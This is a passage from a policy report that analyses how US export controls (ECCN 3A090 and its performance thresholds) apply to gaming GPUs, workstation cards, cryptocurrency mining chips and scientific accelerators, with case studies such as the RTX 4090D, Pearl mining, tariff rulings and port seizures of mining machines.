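A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, like an H100. Its exporter can still try to use a licence exception, which BIS introduced under the heading of "consumer-grade" chips with AI capabilities and split in two in April 2024. Advanced Computing Authorized covers countries that are subject to the chip controls but not to a US arms embargo, and requires no notification. Notified Advanced Computing covers China, the other embargoed countries and companies with a parent in any of them, and requires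 the 25-day notification. If BIS objects, the exporter can apply for a licence, which BIS reviews case by case instead of presuming denial.

The notification procedure suits sales to a known end user much better than retail sales. Under BIS's 2023 guidance, each notification may name only one end user, and a distributor may not be a party to it. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because it looks at the quantity and the end user as well as the chip. Its approval covers only the exporter who asked. The procedure could work for 200 cards going to a named film studio, but most gaming cards go through distributors to shops, and nobody knows the final buyers when the cards leave the factory.

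The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the exception was in practice a new licence requirement. For shop sales in China, it was probably worse than a licence requirement, because exporters could not fill in the form truthfully. Nvidia responded by making slower cards that needed no exception.

### The RTX 4090 and the 4090D

Nvidia released the RTX 4090 in October 2022, five days after BIS issued its first AI chip rule. The rule did not cover the card because, although it was fast enough, it had no fast links to other cards. When BIS dropped the link-speed condition a year later, Nvidia told investors that the new rule covered the 4090 along with the A100 and H100.

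The 4090 has 512 matrix units. Each performs 128 multiply-accumulate operations at 16 bits per tick of a clock that runs at 2.52 billion ticks per second:

- MacTOPS: 512 × 128 × 2.52 billion = about 165.2 trillion per second
- TPP: 2 × 165.2 × 16 = about 5,285
- Density: 5,285 ÷ 608.5 square millimetres = about 8.7

For the Chinese market Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, with 456 working matrix units and the same clock speed:

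- MacTOPS: 456 × 128 × 2.52 billion = about 147.1 trillion per second
- TPP: 2 × 147.1 × 16 = about 4,707
- Density: 4,707 ÷ 608.5 = about 7.7

The area is the same in both calculations because BIS counts the whole die, including any parts the maker has switched off. The 4090D's TPP is 2% below 4,800, and Nvidia sells it for games, so 3A090 does not cover it. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reached the same conclusion about its exports.

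If Nvidia marketed the 4090D for data centres, the same silicon would fall under 3A090.a, the strictest class, because its density of 7.7 is above 5.92. It would not qualify for the exception.

The L20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for China, shows how much difference the gaming label makes. It uses the same silicon design as the 4090. The density limit of 3.2 caps a data-centre product of that size at a TPP of about 1,947, and Nvidia set the L20 at 1,912. The 4090D, a gaming card, has about two and a half times the L20's TPP and somewhat more memory bandwidth, but it needed no licence.

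The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that there was no logical reason for density to disqualify a data-centre chip below 4,800 from the licence exception when BIS leaves a non-data-centre chip of the same speed alone. BIS uses density to stop customers from linking many small chips, but customers can also link gaming cards, though less conveniently, so the objection is sound if one considers only the silicon. BIS's position depends on the rest of the product, such as its cooling, links and support.

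### The 5090 family

The RTX 5090 of January 2025 is faster than the 4090 and has a larger chip, at about 750 square millimetres. Nvidia advertises it at 3,352 "AI TOPS", a 4-bit speed that assumes sparsity. To calculate TPP, an exporter must halve that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiply by four bits, which gives about 6,704.

Nvidia made a version of the 5090 for China, the 5090D, at the same time. It kept all the graphics cores and memory but slowed the matrix units by 29%, to 2,375 "AI TOPS". This mostly affected AI work, so the cut was better aimed than the one in the 4090D, which also lost graphics cores. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the 5090D with the 5090D V2, which has the same arithmetic speed but less memory and a slower connection to it.

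| Card | TPP | Density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sold for games | If sold for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 | 1,008 | 3A090.a, exception possible | 3A090.a |
| 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 | 1,008 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 | 1,792 | 3A090.a, exception possible | 3A090.a |
| 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 | 1,792 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
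| 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 | 1,344 | Not covered | 3A090.a |

The 5090D V2 was probably a response to the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 and chips with similar memory bandwidth. Reuters later reported that the limit began at 1,400 gigabytes per second. The 5090D was above that figure and the V2 is just below it. The published thresholds don't include this limit, so an exporter who worked only from the control list would have classified the two cards identically.

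### Workstation cards and China's own restrictions

Workstation cards are used in the desktop computers of engineers, architects and animators. They often use the same chips as gaming cards but have more memory and cost much more. The data-centre test is hard to apply to them because makers sell them for professional computing, including AI, and an engineer's desktop may do the same job as a small server.

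Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, released in 2025, has 96 gigabytes of memory and a TPP of about 8,000. Nvidia sells it in desktop versions and in a fanless "Server Edition". All are fast enough to fall under 3A090.a, but only the desktop versions could plausibly qualify for the consumer exception. Whether a card counts as a workstation or data-centre product would matter even more for a slower card. To avoid the controls, a product with the 5090's silicon can have a TPP of up to 4,800 as a workstation card but must stay below 2,400 as a data-centre card.

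Nvidia made the RTX Pro 6000D for China. Reuters put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the reported limit of 1,400, and its price at about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000). Large Chinese companies showed little interest, partly because they could buy a smuggled 5090 for less than half as much. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the card. China blocked it to favour domestic chips, although the United States had allowed its export.

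The Chinese restrictions have been hard to follow and do not seem to have worked well. In June, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* that companies were still using banned Nvidia hardware, including RTX cards, at double the normal price. Whether China had also banned the 5090D V2 was disputed the same month. Colorful, a Chinese graphics card maker, said China had never banned it (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

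By November the shortage had spread to cards that comply with US rules, which apparently include the RTX Pro 5500, a newer workstation model. Rented computers abroad were also running short, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A Chinese buyer therefore has to pass two tests with different aims, and an exporter who has cleared a card under US rules still does not know whether the customer may accept it.

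### Nvidia's driver licence

Nvidia has its own rule against using gaming cards in data centres. A graphics card needs a driver, the software through which the computer controls it, and the user must accept Nvidia's licence to install one. In late 2017 Nvidia added a clause to the licence for its GeForce gaming drivers stating that the software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except that "blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted".

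The clause protects Nvidia's prices, since a data-centre card can cost ten times as much as a gaming card with similar arithmetic. Nvidia gave a technical reason, that it had not designed gaming cards to run around the clock in dense racks. That reason would apply equally to cryptocurrency mining, which also runs around the clock. The more likely explanation for the exception is commercial, because miners were buying gaming cards in large numbers and would not have paid data-centre prices. (Nvidia changed its approach to miners in 2021, when it began to slow mining on some cards.)

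For an export officer, the driver licence is useful evidence that Nvidia does not market GeForce cards for data centres, but it is a much weaker barrier to their use there. It is a software contract that only Nvidia can enforce, and neither the licence nor the BIS rule defines a data centre. A company willing to evade export controls is unlikely to be deterred by having to breach a driver licence. Nvidia also said in 2017 that it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards on a smaller scale.

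### How much AI work gaming cards could do

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, studied whether China could get around the controls by stockpiling gaming cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, simulates three scenarios up to 2035:

- In the baseline scenario, Chinese buyers import cards legally and keep their purchases small enough to avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming cards stays the same.
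- In the massive investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because BIS would react, and treats it as an upper bound.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, they have less access to legal imports and must also rely on smuggling.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. The cards would be enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to use. They would not be enough to keep up with the leading companies. Together, they would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power IAPS expected from China's own AI chips.

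The main attraction of gaming cards is their price. IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. But it estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035. Buyers would also need to adapt the software and fit bulky cards into racks without the maker's support. IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could solve these problems. It cites news reports that Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for servers. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops in China that work on banned GPUs.

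The H100 has three times the TPP of the 4090 and 3.3 times its memory bandwidth, which agrees with the IAPS speed estimate for 2025. The gap is wider in Nvidia's next generation, where the B300 has about four and a half times the memory bandwidth of the 5090 and more than five times its speed at 16 bits. By the end of 2025, the gap in specifications had therefore nearly reached the size IAPS expected in 2035. IAPS had noted that Nvidia has a commercial reason to widen it, because customers who could train large models on gaming cards would not buy the more expensive AI chips.

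A buyer who needs five 5090 gaming cards to match the speed of one B300 still spends less on chips, because a 5090 has a list price of about $2,000 and a B300 costs tens of thousands of dollars. But the five cards need more servers and space, and they draw up to about 2,900 watts, compared with up to about 1,400 for the B300.

GPT-4 is also a dated benchmark. Chinese companies reached that level by the end of 2024 with data-centre chips, and their best open models are now only some months behind the leading American ones. IAPS wrote that the likelihood of a stockpile depends mainly on the alternatives, namely domestic chips, smuggled accelerators and foreign cloud services. The H200, which has three times the TPP of a 4090, became another alternative in January 2026, when BIS began considering licences for it. Gaming cards become more attractive when these sources run short, as two of them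 had by November 2026.

### Training over the internet

IAPS was mainly concerned about one owner holding a large number of cards. Since 2024 several groups have trained models on computers scattered around the world, which raises the question of whether gaming cards in homes and offices could do the same work.

The obstacle to training a model across separate sites is communication. Ordinary training of a model with 10 billion weights, at 32 bits each, requires exchanging 40 gigabytes of results per step, which would take more than five minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes.

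The company Prime Intellect used a version of this to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that it finished in November 2024. The sites exchanged results every 100 steps and shortened each number to 8 bits, so they sent 10 gigabytes instead of 4,000. The training used up to 14 servers at a time across three continents, each with eight H100s rather than gaming cards.

Memory is a second obstacle for gaming cards. While training a model with 10 billion weights, a computer typically stores each weight and two running averages for it, about 120 gigabytes in all. A 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so even this model, which is small by current standards, needs at least four cards. In 2025 Pluralis Research let anyone with a 16-gigabyte card help train a model with about 7.5 billion weights. It split the model among the participants so no one had to hold all of it, but they had to exchange data far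 more often than with DiLoCo.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results, is better suited to cards in separate locations. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, and a remote computer only has to send back text and occasionally download new weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way in 2025. Outside contributors generated attempts while a central cluster updated the model. A model of that size takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on one 4090. Leading companies now put much more of their computing into this kind of training than they did when IAPS made its estimates, so the IAPS comparison for large training runs probably understates what gaming cards could contribute.

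Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing power as the leading companies' runs. It also found that the internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the companies' runs. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, but growth from such a small base usually slows.

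This evidence doesn't undermine the data-centre test as an export control, which is meant to make large-scale AI slower and more expensive for a rival. It is a bigger problem for a treaty banning large training runs, because anyone who cheated would do so secretly and might spread the work over many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that inspectors could ignore even fairly small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips. If the treaty copied the US exemption for gaming cards, a cheater could choose from tens of millions of uncounted chips.

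### Whether the test is the right one

When the Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that extended chip licensing to the whole world, Nvidia objected that it covered technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) complained that the rule also covered older chips used in gaming, education and agriculture.

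The complaint was a somewhat exaggerated description of that rule, which kept the exemption for gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 and left the consumer exception in place for faster ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

The complaint gets stronger over time because the 4,800 threshold is fixed. The RTX 4080, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 3,120, and its successor, the RTX 5080, has about 3,600. Two more increases of about 15 percent would bring a card that sells for about half the price of a 5090 up to the threshold.

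In its 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt mass-market chips, meaning those that anyone can buy from stock in a shop or online and install without much help. It argued that the way these chips are sold makes effective control impossible. It modeled the exemption on a US rule about software.

Software is a poor comparison because buyers can copy a program without limit, while every card has to be manufactured. The exemption would also have no upper limit on speed, so a maker could exempt a very powerful chip by selling it in shops. There is also evidence of organised demand for the cards. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026) reports that US prosecutors have accused the head of a California technology company of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, in a case that also names both gaming cards. The association could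 answer that such cases prove its point that control is impossible. They do show that controls can be evaded, but smugglers' customers pay more and get fewer cards than they would in an open market.

Critics on the other side object that the test depends on a label, which the maker chooses. The 4090D and the L20 support this objection. A physical test would be harder to manipulate through marketing, but it is difficult to find one that works. Gaming cards hardly ever have HBM, but a rule based on HBM or dedicated links would have missed Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card with a TPP of about 5,900 that uses GDDR memory, as gaming cards do, and has no dedicated links.

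IAPS advised BIS to keep the data-centre test for now. It knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not get around, though it hoped that BIS would eventually find one. It recommended refusing the exception for any gaming card that suits large AI workloads and for companies on US blacklists. Exporters would have to check their customers as a condition of using the exception. IAPS also asked Nvidia and its competitors to make the two kinds of card more physically distinct.

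The 4,800 ceiling limits the harm a misleading label can do. A gaming label exempts a chip from the entry completely only if its TPP is below 4,800, which is less than a third of an H100's and under a tenth of a B300's. Above that, the label may still qualify the chip for the consumer exception, but an exporter shipping to China must notify BIS, which can demand a licence. A false label could do more harm in countries where the exporter does not have to notify anyone. As data-centre chips get faster, the ceiling will fall further behind the best of them unless BIS raises it as quickly. Raising it to spare ordinary gamers also makes a false label more valuable, so a drafter should first check the memory bandwidth of the cards that would become exempt.

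## Mining chips

A Bitcoin mining ASIC can't do the arithmetic of a neural network, so its TPP is zero however fast it mines. An exporter can tell it from an AI accelerator without considering its market or label. Some other cryptocurrencies use chips that are harder to classify. Since April 2026, miners of one currency, Pearl, have been doing the same matrix multiplication as AI models, often on the same hardware.

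### What a Bitcoin mining ASIC does

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger. Each block has an 80-byte header that summarises its contents. One field in the header, a 32-bit number called the nonce, has no meaning, so the miner can set it to anything. The miner runs the header through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random, and then hashes the result again. If the final number is below a target set by the network, the miner earns the reward for the block. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again, because nobody knows a method much better than trying at random.

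A mining ASIC does this with fixed circuits:

1. The machine's control board works out the part of the hash that does not depend on the nonce. It sends the result, called a midstate, to the chip with the rest of the header.
2. The chip inserts a nonce and starts the first SHA-256, which has 64 rounds. In each round, circuits rotate 32-bit numbers, combine their bits with simple logic and add them. Rotation takes no circuitry at all, because the designer only has to cross the wires.
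3. The second SHA-256 adds another 64 rounds.
4. The chip compares the result with the target and reports the nonce only if it succeeds.

The chip has a separate circuit for every round, so the whole calculation is a pipeline of 128 stages. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) describes this design in an early mining chip called Goldstrike 1. A new nonce enters each pipeline at every clock tick while the earlier ones move to the next stage, so each pipeline finishes one attempt per tick.

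A chip contains many copies of this pipeline. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, uses 195 chips in its Antminer S21 Pro to reach 234 trillion hashes per second, according to No BS Bitcoin's *bitaxeGamma 5th major revision with BM1370 ASIC from Antminer S21 Pro*. Each chip therefore makes about 1.2 trillion attempts per second, which takes about 2,000 pipelines running at 600 million ticks per second.

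At that speed a chip tries all 4.3 billion nonces in less than four milliseconds. It then needs only a few dozen bytes of new data to continue, so it has almost no memory and very slow links. The mining chip in Intel's *Energy Efficient Hashing for the Future* sits on a chain of up to 256 chips and communicates at no more than 10 megabits per second. The H100's links to other chips are about 700,000 times as fast.

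Designers save more space because most of the input never changes. According to *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013), a mining chip can skip six rounds, and rearranging the sums leaves only two full additions in each of the others. *AsicBoost* (2016) describes another shortcut, trying several midstates with each nonce so that part of the circuit can stay idle. A chip built with such shortcuts cannot hash an ordinary file.

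### Why its TPP is zero

Bitmain's Antminer S23 came out in January 2026. ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer S23 (318Th/s)* lists it at 318 trillion hashes per second and 3,498 watts. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only multiply-accumulate operations towards TPP, and it defines them as D = A × B + C. A SHA-256 pipeline adds but never multiplies, so the calculation for each of the S23's hashing chips is:

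- MacTOPS: 0
- TPP: 2 × 0 × 32 = 0
- Density: 0 ÷ die area = 0

If BIS counted additions, one chip from the S21 Pro would score about 45,000, nearly three times the H100's TPP. Each attempt takes about 1,200 additions of 32-bit numbers, so the chip performs about 1,400 trillion additions per second, and multiplying that by 32 bits gives the score. The 2022 rule left "operations" undefined, but it also required links of 600 gigabytes per second, far faster than those on mining chips.

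3A090 covers ASICs, so a mining chip falls outside it only because of the kind of arithmetic it performs. An Antminer's control board has a small general-purpose processor that can multiply, but such processors typically have a TPP of a few dozen at most, and the lowest threshold is 1,600.

An inspector can usually recognise a mining machine by looking inside. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Request for Reconsideration of NY N297495* (2019) describes the older Antminer S9 as an aluminium case with two fans, a control board with a network port, and three boards covered in small ASICs. The S9 has no memory stacks, no display connector and nowhere to attach a disk.

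The manufacturing process is a much poorer guide to a chip's purpose. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Bitmain's S21 chips on its 5-nanometre process, according to nicosmid's *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining Isn’t Power. It’s Silicon*, and the H100 uses a process from the same family. A mining company can also move into AI, although its mining chips can't be repurposed for it. The US mining-machine maker Auradine has renamed itself Velaura AI and now designs circuits for AI accelerators.

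### Mining that depends on memory

Some cryptocurrencies adopted algorithms meant to make ASICs less useful. The best known is Ethash, which Ethereum used until it gave up mining in September 2022. For each hash, the miner had to fetch 64 pieces of data, of 128 bytes each, from unpredictable places in a dataset that grew from 1 gigabyte to more than 5. One hash therefore needed 8,192 bytes from memory and little arithmetic, so a card's top speed depended on its memory bandwidth:

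- RTX 3090: 936 billion bytes per second ÷ 8,192 = about 114 million hashes per second
- H100: 3,350 billion bytes per second ÷ 8,192 = about 409 million hashes per second

Gaming GPUs offered fast memory at a low price, and Ethereum miners bought them in large numbers.

ASIC makers entered the Ethash market anyway. Bitmain advertised its 2022 Antminer E9 at 2,400 million hashes per second. At that speed, its chips together must read about 19.7 trillion bytes per second, nearly six times the H100's memory bandwidth. But their TPP is still zero or close to it, because Ethash multiplies only by one fixed constant, which a few adders can do, and then combines the result with other data using bitwise logic instead of addition.

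A rule that restricted hardware on memory bandwidth alone could wrongly flag a mining machine with high memory bandwidth. Drafters who add a memory limit to catch chips like the H20 can avoid this error by applying it only to chips that also reach a modest TPP.

Reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) cause a different difficulty because the owner can erase a mining design and load another. *A Standalone FPGA-based Miner for Lyra2REv2 Cryptocurrencies* (2019) describes a miner for an algorithm that passes data through a chain of hash functions. The design again consists of pipelines of adders, and the pipeline for the first function alone works on 56 inputs at once. But large FPGAs also have ready-made multipliers. BIS calculates TPP from the chip's theoretical peak, so a mining design loaded at the time of export should not affect the chip's classification.

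### Zero-knowledge chips

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true, for example that a computer ran a program correctly, without revealing the data behind it. Several cryptocurrency networks use these proofs to check large batches of transactions with little computation. One of them, Aleo, has based its mining on the arithmetic used in such proofs, and manufacturers sell ASICs for this mining.

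Producing a proof takes a very large number of whole-number multiplications, often on numbers about 256 bits long, though newer methods use 31-bit numbers. A typical step multiplies two numbers, adds a third and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. This is a multiply-accumulate with an extra step, so a chip for such work contains many multipliers and may have a TPP well above zero. The notes to 3A090 do not make clear whether an operation that keeps only the remainder counts.

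If it counts, the TPP score depends heavily on the width of the multipliers. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of its width, but its TPP grows only in proportion to the width. A 256-bit multiplier takes up about as much circuitry as 1,024 8-bit multipliers but adds only 32 times as much TPP as a single 8-bit multiplier.

The H100 scores 15,830 at 8 bits. A chip with the same amount of multiplier circuitry would score about 4,000 if that circuitry were arranged as 32-bit multipliers, and about 500 as 256-bit multipliers. These rough figures ignore the circuits for taking remainders. They suggest that a chip for 256-bit proofs is unlikely to reach any threshold, but 3A090 could cover a large chip for the newer methods if its maker sold it for data centres.

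Flagging a proof chip as an AI accelerator because of its score would probably be a false alarm. A 32-bit multiplier handles one 8-bit AI weight at a time, just as an 8-bit multiplier does, so the chip's useful speed at 8 bits would be only a quarter of what its score implies. Many proof chips also have fixed pipelines that can't run a neural network. A few are programmable, and an officer would need to know which operations their instructions allow.

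### Mining by matrix multiplication

Bitcoin's calculations have no use outside Bitcoin, and computer scientists have long looked for mining work that is useful for something else. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) proposes a method based on matrix multiplication, the main operation of AI. A miner who needs to multiply two matrices for a customer or an AI model can use the same calculation to enter a mining lottery.

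The difficulty is that the miner chooses the matrices and could choose easy ones, such as matrices full of zeros. The method prevents this in four steps:

1. The miner hashes A and B together with data from the network to produce two unpredictable matrices of noise, E and F.
2. The miner multiplies A + E by B + F, in small blocks.
3. The miner hashes the running totals during the multiplication. A low enough hash wins.
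4. The miner removes the effect of the noise and is left with the product of A and B.

If the noise were completely random, removing it would take two more full multiplications, so an honest miner would do three times the work of a cheat who skipped that step. Komargodski and colleagues therefore build the noise from much smaller matrices. If A and B are 10,000 by 10,000 and the noise comes from matrices 100 numbers wide, the full product takes a trillion multiply-accumulates and removing the noise takes about 4% more.

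Simpler noise would let a miner cheat by setting A and B to zero and multiplying only the noise, which is quick. The method blocks this by hashing the running totals instead of the final answer, which should force every miner to do the whole calculation. The argument that this works depends on an unproven conjecture about how hard certain equations are to solve.

Pearl began using the method on 27 April 2026, according to Philpot (2026). Its coin's price rose quickly, and Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) cited a tracker's estimate that one RTX 5090 could earn about $33.80 a day, though returns were already falling. Kryptex's *How to mine Pearl (PRL)* (2026) explains that mining Pearl relies on a GPU's tensor cores, as AI work does.

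Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, estimated that in late May the Pearl network had computing power equal to about 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards and drew about 112 megawatts. Basu also sorted 8,012 machines in one mining pool by speed and found that about 3.6% were at least as fast as an H100. Most of the rest appeared to be gaming cards, although speed alone can't distinguish a 3090 from an older A100. At June prices, Basu calculated a return of 9% on a rented H100 and 22% on a rented RTX 4090, so Pearl mining could be profitable on both classes of chip.

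Very little of this work seems to have been useful. Pearl's network checks whether a miner did the multiplication correctly, not whether anyone needed the result. Basu searched the most widely used mining program for traces of AI software and found none, though a program can hide such traces. The program also used only about 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for most language models. Basu then wrote a miner that multiplied random numbers, and the pool accepted its results from an Nvidia gaming card and from AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator.

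Pearl's arithmetic uses whole numbers between -64 and 64, which fit in 8 bits. An ASIC built to mine Pearl would therefore be full of 8-bit multiply-accumulate units, and its TPP could be as high as an AI accelerator's. Pearl mining used less than 30% of the memory bandwidth of the cards that Basu tested, so a designer could save money by leaving out fast memory, which might make the chip poor at AI. But a designer could also include fast memory and sell an AI accelerator as a mining machine.

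A mining label wouldn't exempt a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more from 3A090. Below that, the data-centre test applies, and BIS has not made clear whether a mining site is a data centre. Nvidia's driver licence treats some mining sites as data centres, but a maker could argue that they aren't and claim the same exemption as a gaming card.

A drafter who wants to spare miners should therefore exempt chips without multiply-accumulate units rather than "mining chips". That wording would exempt Bitcoin machines but not Pearl machines, and it would still work if other currencies followed Pearl. *SEDULity* (2025) proposes training AI models as the mining task, and *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) proposes running them. *SEDULity* also notes that miners may need longer to download customers' matrices than to multiply them, so mining by matrix multiplication suits those who already have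 the data, such as AI companies.

### Tariff codes

Customs officers use tariff codes, which are based on different criteria from export controls. The United States has classified three kinds of mining hardware in separate decisions.

| Hardware | Decision | Code | Description of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 and DragonMint, with mining ASICs | 2018, confirmed 2019 | 8543.70.99 | Electrical machines not listed elsewhere |
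| PandaMiner B3 Plus, with eight gaming cards | 2020 | 8543.70.99 | Electrical machines not listed elsewhere |
| Nvidia CMP 170HX, a GPU board for miners | 2026 | 8473.30.1180 | Parts of computers |

The importer of the first two machines wanted them classified as computers under heading 8471, which requires that the user can program the machine freely. The importer pointed out that an S9 could run Linux and print the word "hello". U.S. Customs and Border Protection replied that the owner could not install or remove programs and that the ASICs could only mine.

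U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied the same reasoning to a machine with very different chips in *Protest and Application for Further Review No 3029-18-100036* (2020). The machine was a box holding eight Nvidia GTX 1060 cards, which people also bought to play games. The cards could run other programs, but the box as sold could not, so the agency gave it the same tariff code as an ASIC miner. An export officer would look at each chip instead. A GTX 1060 has a TPP of only about 140, but a similar box of newer cards could contain chips that need a licence and still have the same tariff code.

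The CMP 170HX uses Nvidia's GA100, the chip in the A100, with several functions disabled. Atlas Power, which imported the boards, wanted to use an exclusion for graphics boards to avoid a 25% duty on Chinese goods. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), the government argued before the U.S. Court of International Trade that the boards should be classified with other electrical machines. The court disagreed because the boards work only inside a computer, and the government's expert had accepted that Atlas could install a different operating system on its servers. But the court refused the exclusion because Nvidia had removed the boards' ability to produce images.

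The same code, 8473.30.1180, also covers ordinary graphics cards, as the wording of the exclusions shows. A customs declaration with that code could therefore describe a gaming card or a mining card built on data-centre silicon. In all these decisions, the code depended on whether the owner could reprogram the machine, not on the chip's speed.

Tariff codes still affect what importers pay. Compass Mining (2025) told its customers that ASIC miners did not benefit when the White House exempted computers under 8471 from new tariffs in April 2025. The January 2026 tariff on AI chips uses both codes and performance. It lists codes including 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 but applies only to products whose chips meet its technical limits, according to EY (2026). Importers of other goods under those codes can claim an exemption under code 9903.79.02, according to White & Case. Customs officers can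 therefore start with a broad code and use TPP to narrow it, but they then have to rely on the importer's figures or test the chip.

### Mining machines held at US ports

In autumn 2024, U.S. Customs and Border Protection began holding shipments of Bitmain's Antminer S21 and T21. Early reports came only from Detroit and San Francisco, but the delays later spread to many ports. By early 2025 the agency was also holding machines from MicroBT and Canaan, two other Chinese makers, and had begun seizing Bitmain's machines, according to Blockspace (2025), which covers the mining industry. One company told Blockspace that it had lost $5 million worth of equipment this way.

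Blockspace obtained a letter about the seizure of an S21 Pro at San Francisco airport on 10 January 2025. The stated legal ground was a law that lets customs seize goods that break certain health, safety or conservation rules. The letter cited provisions on unauthorised communications equipment, radio interference and equipment that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not approved. Blockspace reported that customs acted at the FCC's request. Any digital machine gives off some radio noise, so the FCC's limits can apply to a miner even if it has no radio.

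The reported suspicion was about AI chips. Blockspace thought customs had probably held the first machines because they contained chips from Sophgo, a Chinese company that US officials suspected of helping Huawei get chips from TSMC. Neither customs nor the FCC confirmed this to Blockspace, and the quoted parts of the letter do not mention AI or Sophgo. BIS put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025, but that list restricts exports to a company and does not by itself ban imports of machines containing its chips. The extension to MicroBT and Canaan also fits the radio explanation better, unless officials suspected those companies of using the same parts.

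By March 2025 the government had begun to release the machines. Taras Kulyk, who runs the mining-equipment broker Synteq Digital, told Reuters that thousands had been released and that as many as 10,000 had been held at one point. Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor Technology said that only a minority of the held shipments had been released. Both men, who had a commercial interest in the machines, said the concerns about radio emissions were groundless, and Kulyk blamed customs officials who disliked Bitcoin. Customs gave Reuters no immediate comment.

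If the reported suspicion about Sophgo was right, the chips were probably on the control boards, since the hashing chips can't run AI models. A control-board chip would be far too slow to reach any threshold in 3A090, so officials would have been concerned about its maker. An importer could not have settled either issue with the machine's hash rate or TPP. It would have needed a laboratory report on radio emissions to address the FCC's concern, and a list of every chip on the control board and its maker to address the suspicion about Sophgo.

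## Scientific accelerators and supercomputers

Scientific accelerators perform the same multiply-accumulate operations as AI accelerators, but on longer numbers. The US rules have no separate class for them, so a chip that a laboratory buys for climate simulation may need the same licence as one that a company buys for chatbots. That would be a false alarm if the rules were aimed only at AI, but the United States also wants to slow Chinese supercomputing. Supercomputer builders have traditionally measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

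### Why simulations use 64-bit numbers

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Simulations need the extra digits partly because they often subtract nearly equal numbers. For example, a bridge simulation calculates the strain in a beam from tiny changes in the positions of points along it. If a point 100 metres along the beam moves by 0.00007 metres, 32-bit arithmetic gets only about one digit of the movement right, because 32-bit numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart.

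Many simulations also solve millions of linked equations at every step. The condition number of such a system measures how much an error in the input can grow in the answer. If it is 10 billion, the answer can lose ten digits of accuracy, which leaves about six in a 64-bit calculation and none in a 32-bit one.

Some scientific work can be done with fewer than 64 bits. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its main physics model mostly in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021, with 64 bits for a few sensitive steps. In 2024 researchers used a chip with no 64-bit units, from the AI company Cerebras, to simulate the movement of atoms in metals 179 times as fast as on the Frontier supercomputer.

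Programmers can also mix precisions to solve a large set of equations. They do most of the work in 16-bit arithmetic to get a rough answer, then use 64-bit arithmetic to measure how far that answer is from satisfying the equations. They solve for a correction with the rough method and repeat until the error is small enough. By June 2025 El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had reached 1.7 exaflops (1.7 × 10^18 operations per second) on the standard 64-bit benchmark and 16.7 exaflops on a mixed-precision version. The method fails when the condition number, which measures how sensitive the solution is to small errors, is too high. Where it works, a chip's low-precision speed is useful for science too.

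### 64-bit speed and TPP compared

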